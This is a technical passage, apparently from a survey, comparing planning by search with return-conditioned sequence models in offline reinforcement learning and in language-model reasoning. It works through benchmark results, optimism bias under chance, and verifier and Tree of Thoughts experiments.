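Beam search beat conditioning by 4.2 points on average and won on seven of the nine datasets. About four fifths of the margin came from the three medium-replay datasets, where good and bad play are most thoroughly mixed. The choice of bins had a larger effect than this margin. Beam search averaged 78.9 with quantile bins but 72.6 with uniform bins, which is below the Decision Transformer. Nearly all of that difference comes from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the score fell from 95.0 to 40.8 because the wide range of velocities made uniform bins too coarse for precise movement.

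Published baselines vary by similar amounts. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) lists the Decision Transformer at 79.4 on Walker2d medium-replay, while Janner and colleagues report 66.6. That single entry raises the Decision Transformer's average to 76.2. The locomotion results show that beam search turns a learned sequence model into a competent planner, but they are weak evidence that it does better than conditioning.

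### AntMaze and the borrowed value function

The gap was much larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Over five datasets the Decision Transformer averaged 11.8, scoring zero on all but the smallest maze. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), another method that learns action values, averaged 63.2. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 using IQL's learned value function. Janner and colleagues used it in place of the model's own return-to-go estimates, which carried too little information to guide the search on these tasks.

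A value function of this type, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. IQL learns it by dynamic programming, which repeatedly updates the value of each step from the value of the next one:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. IQL approximates the maximum using only actions in the records.

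Suppose one recorded run went from the entrance to a crossroads and then missed the goal, and another went from the crossroads to the goal. No run that started at the entrance earned a reward, so a model that conditions on success has no successful example to imitate there. Dynamic programming gives the crossroads a high value because of the second run, then passes that value back to the entrance, joining the two runs before any search begins.

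The gap between 84.0 and 11.8 therefore reflects both search and dynamic programming. The comparison with IQL isolates search better because both methods use the same value function. IQL alone accounts for 51 of the 72 points between the Decision Transformer and the guided planner, and search accounts for the other 21. Janner and colleagues suggest that errors in the value function do less harm to a planner that uses it only as a guide than to a policy that IQL extracts from it.

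The paper's table does not include the planner's AntMaze score with its own return estimates or the score of a conditioned model that also had access to IQL's values. These two measurements would have separated the effects further. The scores are also coarse, because each dataset had 15 runs and each run either succeeded or failed. The 66.7 and 60.0 on the two largest-maze datasets represent ten and nine successes.

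### Planning in a compressed space

The Trajectory Transformer performs poorly at controlling complicated bodies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, tested it on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand with 24 joints, and its average score was 20.1. Plain imitation of the same data, without search, averaged 36.7. Every joint adds tokens, so the sequences become long and errors accumulate.

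Their own planner replaces the raw tokens with a learned code. One network compresses three steps of a run into one of 512 code values, and a transformer learns which sequences of codes are likely from a given state. Beam search then runs over codes, and a decoder turns each code sequence back into states, actions and rewards. This planner averaged 51.9 on Adroit and could choose 20 actions per second. On a locomotion set of twelve tasks it scored 82.5, against 82.2 for the Trajectory Transformer. The Trajectory Transformer leads by 78.9 to 74.8 on the nine original tasks, but the newer planner makes up the difference on a four-legged robot with a larger body.

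Jiang and colleagues also put the model's probability into the score, where the Trajectory Transformer left it out. They rank a sequence of $M$ codes $z$ by

$$\text{predicted return}+\alpha\,\ln\min\!\big(P(z\mid s),\,\beta^{M}\big),$$

and set $\alpha$ higher than the largest possible return. While a plan's probability stays above the floor $\beta^M$, the second term is the same for every plan and only the return counts. Below the floor, the penalty outweighs any return. In the example of the four actions, take a floor of 0.05 and $\alpha=100$. The penalty then costs the three ordinary actions 300 points each and the dive 461, so the long step wins by a wide margin even though the dive is on the list. The planner maximizes return among plans that the model considers plausible, and someone has to decide how plausible is plausible enough.

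### Diffusion planners

Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, concluded that the search algorithms used with sequence models were limiting them, and made planning part of generation. He used diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion planner starts with random noise in the shape of a whole trajectory and removes the noise in small steps until a plausible trajectory remains, generating all the time steps together instead of one token at a time.

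There are three common ways to get a plan with a high return from such a model. Janner's planner, Diffuser, uses the gradient of a return predictor to push each denoising step towards higher return. The Decision Diffuser, introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022), conditions on a return, partly to avoid dynamic programming. Because many of the recorded runs are poor, it also exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the return. The third method, best-of-n, selects the best of n plans that the model generates without conditioning on reward. According to *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026), diffusion planners generally act by sampling futures and selecting among them at every step.

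*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n, conditioning and gradient guidance within one system, and is the closest this literature has to a controlled test of search against conditioning. The team trained more than 6,000 models. Their planner generates sequences of future states, and a small second network works out the action that leads to the first of them. For the comparison, they varied only the way of obtaining high returns. On Adroit, best-of-n averaged 69.5, conditioning 67.7, gradient guidance 62.0, and a plan drawn without regard to return 60.9.

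Best-of-n selection narrowly beat conditioning overall because it led by 19 points on one dataset, the expert data for hammering a nail. Conditioning was slightly ahead over the other seven datasets, and also on Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm does chores. The Decision Diffuser did better than both, scoring 71.2, after the team had tried 35 settings per task for it. Lu and colleagues propose that selection works well when the data contain many near-optimal runs, since a few dozen samples will then include a good plan. Conditioning may do better when good runs are scarce. Selection has the practical advantage of not needing a tuned target return.

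The default was 50 plans. This limits the shift at one decision to a factor of 50 and 2.9 nats, but the shifts add up over a run of hundreds of steps.

The final version of this system, Diffusion Veteran, is also relevant to the confound in AntMaze, because Lu and colleagues trained its scorer on the returns that followed in the recorded data, without dynamic programming. The system averaged 83.2 on the four medium and large mazes, compared with 80.0 for the Trajectory Transformer with IQL's value function and 57.1 for IQL alone. The comparison is approximate, because the teams used different versions of the data and Lu and colleagues subtracted a point for every time step, which rewards quicker routes. Even so, a planner can evidently solve these mazes without a value function from dynamic programming.

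A likely reason is that the diffusion model joins pieces of different runs into a path, an ability that Janner's thesis demonstrates. That ability isn't sufficient, since Diffuser averaged only 13.3 on these mazes. Lu and colleagues credit much of their improvement to planning in jumps of several time steps and computing actions separately from states.

### Search against conditioning in 2026

By 2026 the strongest locomotion results came from systems that do not plan. An and Zhou (*DPDP*, 2026) compared the planner Diffusion Veteran with Diffusion-QL, a diffusion model that outputs one action at a time and whose training already includes a value function. They retrained both under matched settings, and Diffusion-QL averaged 88.8 on locomotion to Diffusion Veteran's 83.4. On the mazes the two scored about the same, at 81.4 and 81.2. An and Zhou attribute the locomotion result to the steady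 reward for running, which gives a short-sighted policy all the information it needs.

They then tried to combine the two. The obvious method is to draw several actions that fit the plan and keep the one with the highest value. It helped on locomotion but brought only modest gains on Maze2D, a simpler navigation task. An and Zhou point to the usual limit of selecting from a fixed generator, and add that a longer search for a rare action is more likely to run into errors in the value function. Their system instead changes the probabilities of the actions before it draws one. It multiplies the probability of each action by

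$$\left(\frac{p_Q(a\mid s)}{p_B(a\mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_B$ is the recorded player's distribution, $p_Q$ is that of the value-trained policy, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the change. This is exponential tilting again, with the logarithm of the ratio as the score. The version that builds the change into the network by further training reached 85.7 on the mazes and 84.3 on locomotion.

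Yang and Zhang instead added a value function to a conditioned model. They wanted to fix a defect in conditioning: the Decision Transformer and several successors, particularly on HalfCheetah, behaved almost the same way whatever return a person requested, although Chen and colleagues had found a close match between target and result on other tasks. During training, Yang and Zhang change the target return by a random amount and penalize the network if the value of the predicted action does not move in the same direction. Their system, Q-ALIGN DT, averaged 95.2 on locomotion and cut the typical gap between requested and obtained return from 21.4 points to 9.0.

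The table compares these systems using scores from different papers, so small differences mean little. The AntMaze column covers only the four medium and large mazes.

| System | How it picks an action | Source of its value estimates | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Conditioning on return | None | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| Decision Diffuser | Conditioning on return | None | 81.8 | 3.0 |
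| Trajectory Transformer | Beam search | Recorded returns; IQL on AntMaze | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Diffusion Veteran | Best of 50 plans | Recorded returns | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| Diffusion-QL (An and Zhou's version) | Policy without a plan | Dynamic programming | 88.8 | 81.4 |
| DPDP, further-trained version | Plan, then value-weighted action | Recorded returns for plans, dynamic programming for actions | 84.3 | 85.7 |
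| Q-ALIGN DT | Conditioning on return | Dynamic programming | 95.2 | Not reported for large mazes |

On locomotion tasks, search no longer beats conditioning. The simple search systems and the simple conditioning systems score within a few points of each other, and a conditioned model trained with a value function has the best score. On the mazes, conditioning without any value estimate fails almost completely, and every system that does well has one. Search still leads conditioned models there, though not value-trained policies. On the two medium mazes, Diffusion Veteran scored 89.0 and 87.4, and Q-ALIGN DT scored 85.6 and 76.2 with a margin of error of about five points. Across the table, having a good value estimate explains more of the variation in scores than using search.

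Search can also happen before the robot acts. In *Offline Trajectory Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) slightly altered recorded actions, used transformers to predict the consequences, and in one variant kept the best results by beam search. They added the new runs to the training data, and the Decision Transformer improved on all twelve datasets tested, by 17.2 points on one. A model trained on this data uses only conditioning when it runs, but its base distribution already contains results from an earlier search for reward.

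Yang and Zhang further narrow the distinction between the two methods by proving that, as the requested return grows without limit, their conditioned model outputs the action with the highest value, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. The proof assumes that the value function is fixed and that the dataset covers every possible action, which no real dataset does. At moderate targets, the same network performs at roughly the requested level. On HalfCheetah, higher targets made the robot run faster and lower ones made it move more cautiously. Whoever sets the target therefore determines how close the system comes to maximizing return, and researchers usually test conditioned models with very high targets.

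## Experiments in environments with chance

In the simulators behind the locomotion scores, an action has the same result every time, so a planner loses little by rating each plan on a single predicted future. Where chance affects the result, the same planner can rate an action highly because of one lucky outcome. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) named this error optimism bias in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that beam search over a sequence model and conditioning on a high return both make this error, because they favor the best possible outcome regardless of the average.

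### The two-action example

In a simple example, an agent makes one choice and then stops. Action 1 gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 gives a reward of 6 or 4 with equal probability. The player in the training data chose each action half the time, so a well-trained sequence model gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 1/4.

Beam search treats the action, its result and its reward as one sequence. It ranks the four sequences by reward as 10, 6, 4 and −10, so the agent takes action 1. The model correctly predicts that action 1 can yield +10. The error comes from the ranking, which selects a result along with the action even though the agent controls only the action. Keeping only the most likely result of each action, as the Trajectory Transformer did on Hopper, would not solve the problem, because if +10 came up 51% of the time, the program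 would rate action 1 at 10.

Conditioning on a return of 10 leads to the same choice. Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a_1\mid 10)=\beta(a_1)\,\frac{P(10\mid a_1)}{P(10)}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1,$$

and the probability of action 2 is zero, because action 2 never pays 10. A target of 6 would select action 2, but the person who sets the target would have to know that in advance. A target of 5, the best achievable average, never occurs in the records, so the formula gives 0/0.

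An expected-reward maximizer averages over the results before it compares the actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid a_1]=\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(-10)=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[r\mid a_2]=\tfrac12(6)+\tfrac12(4)=5.$$

It picks action 2. As with the gamble described earlier, a program can approximate these averages by sampling several futures for each action and averaging them. Extra computation makes these estimates more accurate, but makes a program that keeps only the best future for each action more likely to choose wrongly.

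*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the distribution of returns. Conditioning on a high return favours actions whose return distribution has a high upper tail, which is a different problem from finding the action with the highest average return.

### Separate models for the driver and the traffic

Villaflor and colleagues worked on self-driving cars, where the same turn can end safely or in a crash, depending on what other drivers intend. Their system, the SPLT Transformer, splits the sequence model into a policy model, which predicts the car's actions, and a world model, which predicts the next states, rewards and returns. Each model also receives a short code, which it learns to use during training. A policy code might stand for following closely or keeping a distance, and a world code for whether an oncoming car will turn or go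 straight.

Each code has at most four binary digits, so there are at most 16 behaviours and 16 futures. The program predicts the return $\hat R_{ij}$ for every combination of behaviour $i$ and future $j$, up to 256 in all, and chooses

$$\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij}.$$

The car chooses the plan whose worst predicted future is least bad, carries out the plan's first action, and then plans again. In the two-action example, the worst results are −10 and 4, so this rule selects action 2.

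The team first tested the idea on a toy problem. A car follows another car along a straight road for ten seconds, earning a point for each metre it travels and losing 100 points if it crashes. Half the time, the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just short of the 70-metre mark. The other half, it speeds away. The car behind can't tell in advance which will happen. The training data came from controllers that ranged from cautious to reckless.

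Conditioning on the highest recorded return caused a crash every time the lead car braked, so only 50% of runs succeeded. The average score was 28.5. It was low because a car that never slows down covers at most 100 metres if the road stays clear, and otherwise travels about 70 metres and loses 100 points, which averages to at most about 35. Conditioning on a lower target, the average return of the best recorded controller, prevented all crashes but made the car too slow on a clear road, and it scored 68.9. Hand-tuning the target raised the score to 73.4. The max-min planner scored 78.5 without a crash, nearly the same as the best recorded controller's 78.6.

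At its default settings, which keep it close to typical driving, beam search did about as well as plain imitation. When the team loosened the filter on unlikely tokens, the success rate fell to 91.7%, because the search sometimes picked a plan in which both cars kept going at full speed. Even counting these crashes, the average score rose from 58.8 to 67.3, though this was still well below the max-min planner's score.

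### Results in a driving simulator

The team then used CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic lights and other vehicles. For the NoCrash benchmark, they trained on about 300,000 steps of autopilot driving in one town and tested in dense traffic in another. The Leaderboard benchmark adds lane changes and motorway driving, and combines route completion, collisions and traffic violations into one score.

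| Method | Toy problem: success (%) | Toy problem: score | NoCrash: success (%) | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 58.0 | 95.3 | 51.7 |
| Beam search, default settings | 100 | 58.8 | 89.0 | 55.7 |
| Beam search, looser filter | 91.7 | 67.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Conditioning on the highest return | 50 | 28.5 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| Conditioning on a tuned return | 100 | 73.4 | 96.0 | 70.4 |
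| Max-min planner (SPLT) | 100 | 78.5 | 96.3 | 68.5 |
| IQL | Not reported | Not reported | 99.0 | 66.5 |

On NoCrash, beam search and conditioning on the highest return both did worse than imitation, as the optimism account predicts. The max-min planner did better than beam search, but its one-point lead over imitation is smaller than the variation between its training runs. IQL, which does not plan while driving, had the highest success rate and average speed. Villaflor and colleagues regard its value function as a separate advantage that a future planner could add.

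The Leaderboard results fit the account less well. Conditioning on the highest return led to 1.7 collisions per kilometre, though this figure varied widely between training runs, and the max-min planner had 1.9. Imitation, which isn't designed to get high returns, had the most, at 4.6. The tuned target did best overall, but the team found it by trying values in the simulator, and the best value looked arbitrary. An operator who could not test beforehand would have no good way to choose it.

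### Why the worst case is not the average

The max-min rule avoids optimism bias but does not maximize expected reward. Suppose action 1 paid +30 or −10, for an average of 10. An expected-reward maximizer would switch to action 1, while the max-min planner would stay with action 2, because its worst outcome, 4, is better than −10. The rule also ignores how likely each future is, so a rare disaster counts as much as a common one. Villaflor and colleagues chose it for safety-critical driving. It also suits games against an opponent, who will try to bring about the worst case. Their toy problem does not distinguish between the two rules, because reckless driving scores badly under both.

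In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) further object that the codes may themselves reflect luck. During training, the network that assigns the policy code receives the whole recorded run, including what the other cars did. A code could therefore come to mean "drive fast on a road that happened to be clear". Selecting this code would make the car drive fast even if the road was not clear.

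### When conditioning on a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who proved that conditioning can match a maximizer when actions have fixed results, also worked out how quickly this guarantee weakens as chance enters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability, at any step, that the reward or next state differs from its usual value. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of the target return in the records, and $H$ the number of steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. With a well-chosen target, the conditioned policy falls short of the best possible average return by at most

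$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+3\right)H^2.$$

In a ten-step task whose target return occurs in 10% of recorded runs, the loss is at most 0.13 out of a possible 10 if the unusual result happens once in 10,000 steps. If it happens once in 100 steps, the bound is 13, which is uninformative because the return cannot exceed 10.

The loss can be large in practice too, and sometimes no target avoids it. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the recorded player chose the good action only 10% of the time. Successes after the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the records, and successes after the bad action make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A model conditioned on success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed in 90%. Success and failure are the only outcomes, so no other target would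 do better. Yang and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 recorded choices and several probabilities, and in every case conditioning favored neither action.

Conditioning can also need an impractical amount of data, even without chance. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the better first action leads to a situation where the recorded player seldom makes the move that earns a reward. Any moderate return is more common after the worse first action, so conditioning on it favours that action. Conditioning favours the better action only when the return is very high, and collecting a single example of such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ runs for a task of $H$ steps, or ten billion when $H = 20$. Dynamic programming needs only the individual steps to appear somewhere in the data.

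Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that conditioning reliably reaches its goal if and only if looking only at the runs that reached the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The two-action example fails this condition because action 1 wins every time among runs with a return of 10, but actually wins half the time.

More data does not help with this problem. In one test, one action always pays 1 and two gambles lose money on average. A model conditioned on a return of 1 takes one of the gambles a third of the time because that gamble also sometimes pays 1, so the model loses 0.17 on average. On a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, raising the training data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the conditioned model.

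Transitions in text generation are mostly deterministic. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so a model that imitates successful answers isn't copying lucky transitions. Paster and colleagues count conversation as a task that involves chance, since the model doesn't control the other person's replies.

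### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues used their condition to design a fix called ESPER. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters, and its training penalizes clusters that help a second network predict what the environment will do next. The clusters therefore reflect the player's behaviour, and lucky and unlucky outcomes occur in each at their normal rates. ESPER then replaces each run's return with the average return of its cluster and trains an ordinary conditioned model. In the two-action example, runs with action 1 would get the label 0 and runs with action 2 the label 5, so a request for 5 selects the right action.

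On 2048, where the score is the share of games won, ESPER reached 81%, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer and 70% for conservative Q-learning. On Connect Four, against an opponent who sometimes neglects one column, ESPER's average return was 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for conservative Q-learning. The paper gives two figures for the Decision Transformer on this game, 0.80 in its table of results and at most 0.2 in its text, so the size of ESPER's lead over it is unclear.

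Yang and colleagues object that two different behaviours can have the same average return, and a model that conditions on the average will blend them. They condition instead on a learned code for the whole future, and their training penalizes any information in the code about rewards or next states beyond what the past and the chosen action already provide. The program then acts by a form of best-of-n. It draws several codes, each representing a behaviour, estimates the average return that goes with each, and conditions on the code with the highest estimate.

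Yang and colleagues proved that the return estimated this way is correct if the model fits the data perfectly and the codes contain no information about luck. On the test with the 90% and 10% actions, the method came close to the best possible result. On FrozenLake, a game in which the player slips sideways at random, it performed reasonably even with poor training data, while the Decision Transformer did little better than imitation. However, the method maximizes expected return only over behaviours that appear whole in the records, and they acknowledge that it can't join the good parts of different runs.

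### Repeated conditioning

Russo gives a more favourable view of conditioning by considering only tasks that either succeed or fail. He proved that a policy which exactly imitates the successful runs never does worse than the recorded player. For a single decision, the relative gain in the success rate equals

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the actions' success rates}}{\text{mean of the actions' success rates}}\right)^2,$$

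where both quantities weight each action by how often the recorded player chose it. Over several decisions, the gain is at least this large. With the 90% and 10% actions, the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the gain is 178%, which takes the success rate from 18% to 50%. When all actions succeed about equally often, conditioning hardly changes anything. For two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it improves the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

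The guarantee also applies to rewards of any size if success is defined suitably. Russo rescales each return to lie between 0 and 1, then labels the run a success with probability equal to the rescaled return. In the two-action example, returns of +10, −10, 6 and 4 become 1, 0, 0.8 and 0.7, so action 1 has a success rate of 50% and action 2 a rate of 75%. Conditioning on success then picks action 2 with probability 60% and raises the average reward from 2.5 to 3. If only the highest return counts as a success, conditioning picks action 1 every time and the average falls to 0.

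A threshold can still be useful if it isn't too high. Russo illustrates this with 100 actions, 99 of which have volatile rewards averaging 0.5, while the last reliably gives about 0.9. As the threshold rises, conditioning first improves much faster than with the guaranteed labels, because the reliable action's reward exceeds the threshold more often than the others do. Past a certain point, only extremely lucky rewards exceed it, and conditioning does worse than the recorded player.

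Repeating this cautious method brings it close to maximizing reward, even though each round only imitates successful runs. Suppose a person collects new data with the conditioned policy, conditions on success again, and continues. With the 90% and 10% actions, the success rate rises from 18% to 50%, then 82%, then 89%, approaching the maximum of 90%. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that directly increases expected reward, is the special case in which new data arrive after every small update. He leaves open whether repeated conditioning always converges, since it may settle on a poor action and stop exploring.

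Liu and colleagues condition on the highest recorded return-to-go, and they first analyse this method for actions with fixed results. When results depend on chance, the highest recorded return is also the luckiest, so in the two-action example the method would set a target of 10 and choose action 1.

### Averaging over chance

The repair that yields an expected-reward maximizer is to average over what the environment might do before comparing actions. Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, built this into a planner called L-MAP. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries actions repeatedly in the model, samples a result each time, and keeps a running average for every action. At each visit it tries the action with the highest value of

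$$Q(s,z)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,z)}},$$

where $z$ is a code for a short series of actions, $Q$ is its average return so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The second term directs some visits to actions that the search has rarely tried. In the two-action example, $Q$ would approach 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the visits would concentrate on action 2.

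Averaging works only if the codes do not depend on chance outcomes. If the network that assigns the codes receives the return as input, it may give "action 1 that returned +10" its own code, and the average for that code will be 10. L-MAP therefore assigns codes without using the return. Its designers argue that averaging helps even when the environment has no randomness, because compression can give different situations the same code, which makes the results look random to the planner.

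They report that L-MAP beat the Trajectory Transformer, IQL and conservative Q-learning on robot tasks with added randomness, and matched or beat them on the ordinary versions. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, I-TAP, which handles hidden conditions, such as an unseen force pushing on the robot, by inferring them from the last few steps. Its search also favours actions that the sequence model considers likely, but this preference weakens as visits accumulate, so a large enough difference in average return can override it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues report that I-TAP matched or beat strong offline methods on both the ordinary and the random tasks.

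A value function trained by dynamic programming does the same averaging without a search, because its update takes the expectation over next states. This plausibly gives IQL an advantage in traffic, but the driving experiments did not isolate the cause. Yang and Zhang's conditioned model uses such a value function, so their proof that it maximizes expected reward in the limit of a very high requested return holds even in environments with chance. However, they tested it on the standard benchmark tasks.

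These systems maximize expected reward within limits. L-MAP and I-TAP average over results the model predicts, so they ignore any future missing from the model. They consider only actions the model proposes, and beyond the planned steps they rely on return estimates learned from the recorded player's runs. Villaflor and colleagues avoided step-by-step tree search because the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. L-MAP reduces this computation by building much of the tree in parallel beforehand and planning over several actions at a time.

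## Language-model experiments with reranking and tree search

Because text generation is mostly deterministic, a search over text is rarely misled by lucky outcomes, as the planners in traffic were. The main difficulty is scoring the text, because a mistake in the third line of a calculation produces no clear signal like a crash in a driving simulator. Researchers have trained separate models to grade answers, prompted the language model to grade its own steps, and run checks outside the model, such as executing a program.

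Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, put all of these methods into one formula. For a question $Q$, the program returns

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{A}(\pi,Q,C)}V(p).$$

Here $p$ is a complete line of reasoning, $\pi$ is the language model, $C$ is the computation available, $\mathcal{A}$ contains the lines of reasoning that the search reaches with $\pi$ and $C$, and $V$ is the score. The formula has the same form as the definition of the expected-reward maximizer, but $V$ can be anything that rates text, so whether such a system maximizes a reward depends on what the experimenters use for $V$.

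### Trained verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested reranking on arithmetic problems that a bright middle-school student can solve. They collected 8,500 problems, called GSM8K, and set 1,000 aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a mistake in any step usually makes the answer wrong. After further training on the worked solutions, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of problems. By extrapolating the trend over model size, the team estimated that a model trained this way would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80%, nearly 60,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

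Their alternative was best-of-100. They trained a generator on the worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the known answer. They then trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, on these labels to predict how likely a solution was to be correct. For each test problem, they reranked 100 new solutions by the verifier's predictions and chose the top one.

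One test problem is to find how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3. The 6-billion-parameter model multiplied the wrong quantities when it answered once, and got 49. The verifier chose from 100 solutions and picked one with the correct answer, 147.

With the full training set, the small model with a verifier slightly outperformed a single answer from the 175-billion-parameter model. The team equates the gain with that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. With few training problems the verifier did not help, probably because it learned the particular answers before it learned to recognize correct reasoning.

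Reranking also needs variety among the drafts. As the generator trained, its single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked early and then fell sharply, because the model became overconfident and covered fewer possible solutions. The team therefore stopped training it after two passes over the data. When they varied the sizes of the two models separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They infer that verifiers often rely on rough cues and do not check the work thoroughly.

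This search maximizes a predicted probability of correctness. The verifier was trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and a label of 1 or 0, and this error is lowest when the output equals the true share of correct solutions among those the verifier can't tell apart. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that share is the expected reward. An expected-reward maximizer that fully trusted the verifier and chose once among a hundred drafts would therefore pick the same draft as the search. One reason to limit that trust is that the labels also count a solution as correct when it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

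The verifier makes a prediction after every token, and this version eventually outperformed one that judged only complete solutions. Tree search needs such running predictions, but Cobbe and colleagues used them only to rank finished drafts. Accuracy rose with the number of drafts up to about 400 per problem and then declined, which the team attributes to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among several top-ranked drafts improved accuracy further. The best number of drafts to include in the vote was three to five out of 100, and about 30 out of 3,200.

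### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) moved selection to intermediate steps and dropped the separate grader. GPT-4 both proposes and rates the steps, without further training. Each step, called a thought, is a piece of text large enough to judge and small enough for the model to generate varied versions, such as one line of arithmetic or a short plan for an essay.

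Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers, using each number once and only the four basic operations. They took 100 relatively hard puzzles from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, solved 4.0% of the puzzles.

The search has three rounds because combining four numbers takes three operations. In each round, the program prompts the model to list possible next operations on the remaining numbers. It then prompts the model to rate whether each resulting set of numbers can still reach 24. The model tries a few combinations and outputs "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings per set, converts them to numbers, and keeps the round's five best sets. This is a breadth-first search, in which all surviving options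 advance by one step before any goes further. It works like the Trajectory Transformer's beam search, with the model's own ratings in place of predicted reward.

The table shows six possible first steps for the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13. The ratings are invented, and "sure" counts as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? | Three ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
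| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |

With a breadth of five, the program drops only the last row. In the second round, it prompts the model for operations on each of the five remaining sets. One operation on 4, 4, 10 is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, a pair the model can easily evaluate because 4 × 6 = 24. The third round carries out that multiplication, and the program returns (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. With a breadth of one, the program would keep only the first row, which the model rated too highly. No sequence of operations on 5, 10 and 13 gives 24,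 and the program cannot return to a row it has dropped.

| Method | What chooses the output | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | Nothing | 4.0% |
| Chain of thought, 100 attempts | The most common answer | 9.0% |
| Chain of thought, 100 attempts | The true answer | 49% |
| Tree search, breadth 1 | The model's ratings | 45% |
| Tree search, breadth 5 | The model's ratings | 74% |

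The 49% counts a puzzle as solved if any of the hundred attempts is right. For most questions, nobody can check each attempt, so such a figure would be an upper limit on what reranking could achieve. In this game a few lines of code can check an equation, so a practical reranker could also reach 49%. Per puzzle, the search generated about 5,500 tokens and cost $0.74, while the hundred attempts took 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47.

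If every puzzle had the same 4% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts would solve about 98% of the puzzles. They solved half, so the other half must contain puzzles that the model almost never gets right by sampling whole answers. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of attempts could no longer succeed after the first operation, which the model chooses in about its first three words. Tree search can discard such a beginning immediately, and selecting at every step can raise the probability of a rare answer much more than reranking can. Voting returns the answer that the model gives most often, so it maximizes the model's own probability and cannot find a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

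The Game of 24 search maximizes the model's own rating of whether 24 can still be reached. The quality of these ratings mattered less than the quality of the proposals. When GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, did both the proposing and the rating, the success rate was 19%. It was 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, and 31% with GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 rating. This agrees with the finding on large generators and small verifiers.

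When a task has no numerical target, the program has the model compare drafts and vote. For a writing task, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted five times on the best one, and did the same with five passages based on that plan. Members of the research team, who did not know which method had produced which text, preferred the result to a chain-of-thought passage in 41 of 100 pairs, preferred the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the rest similar. On 100 GSM8K problems, the same procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86% to 90%, because the model already solved most of them.

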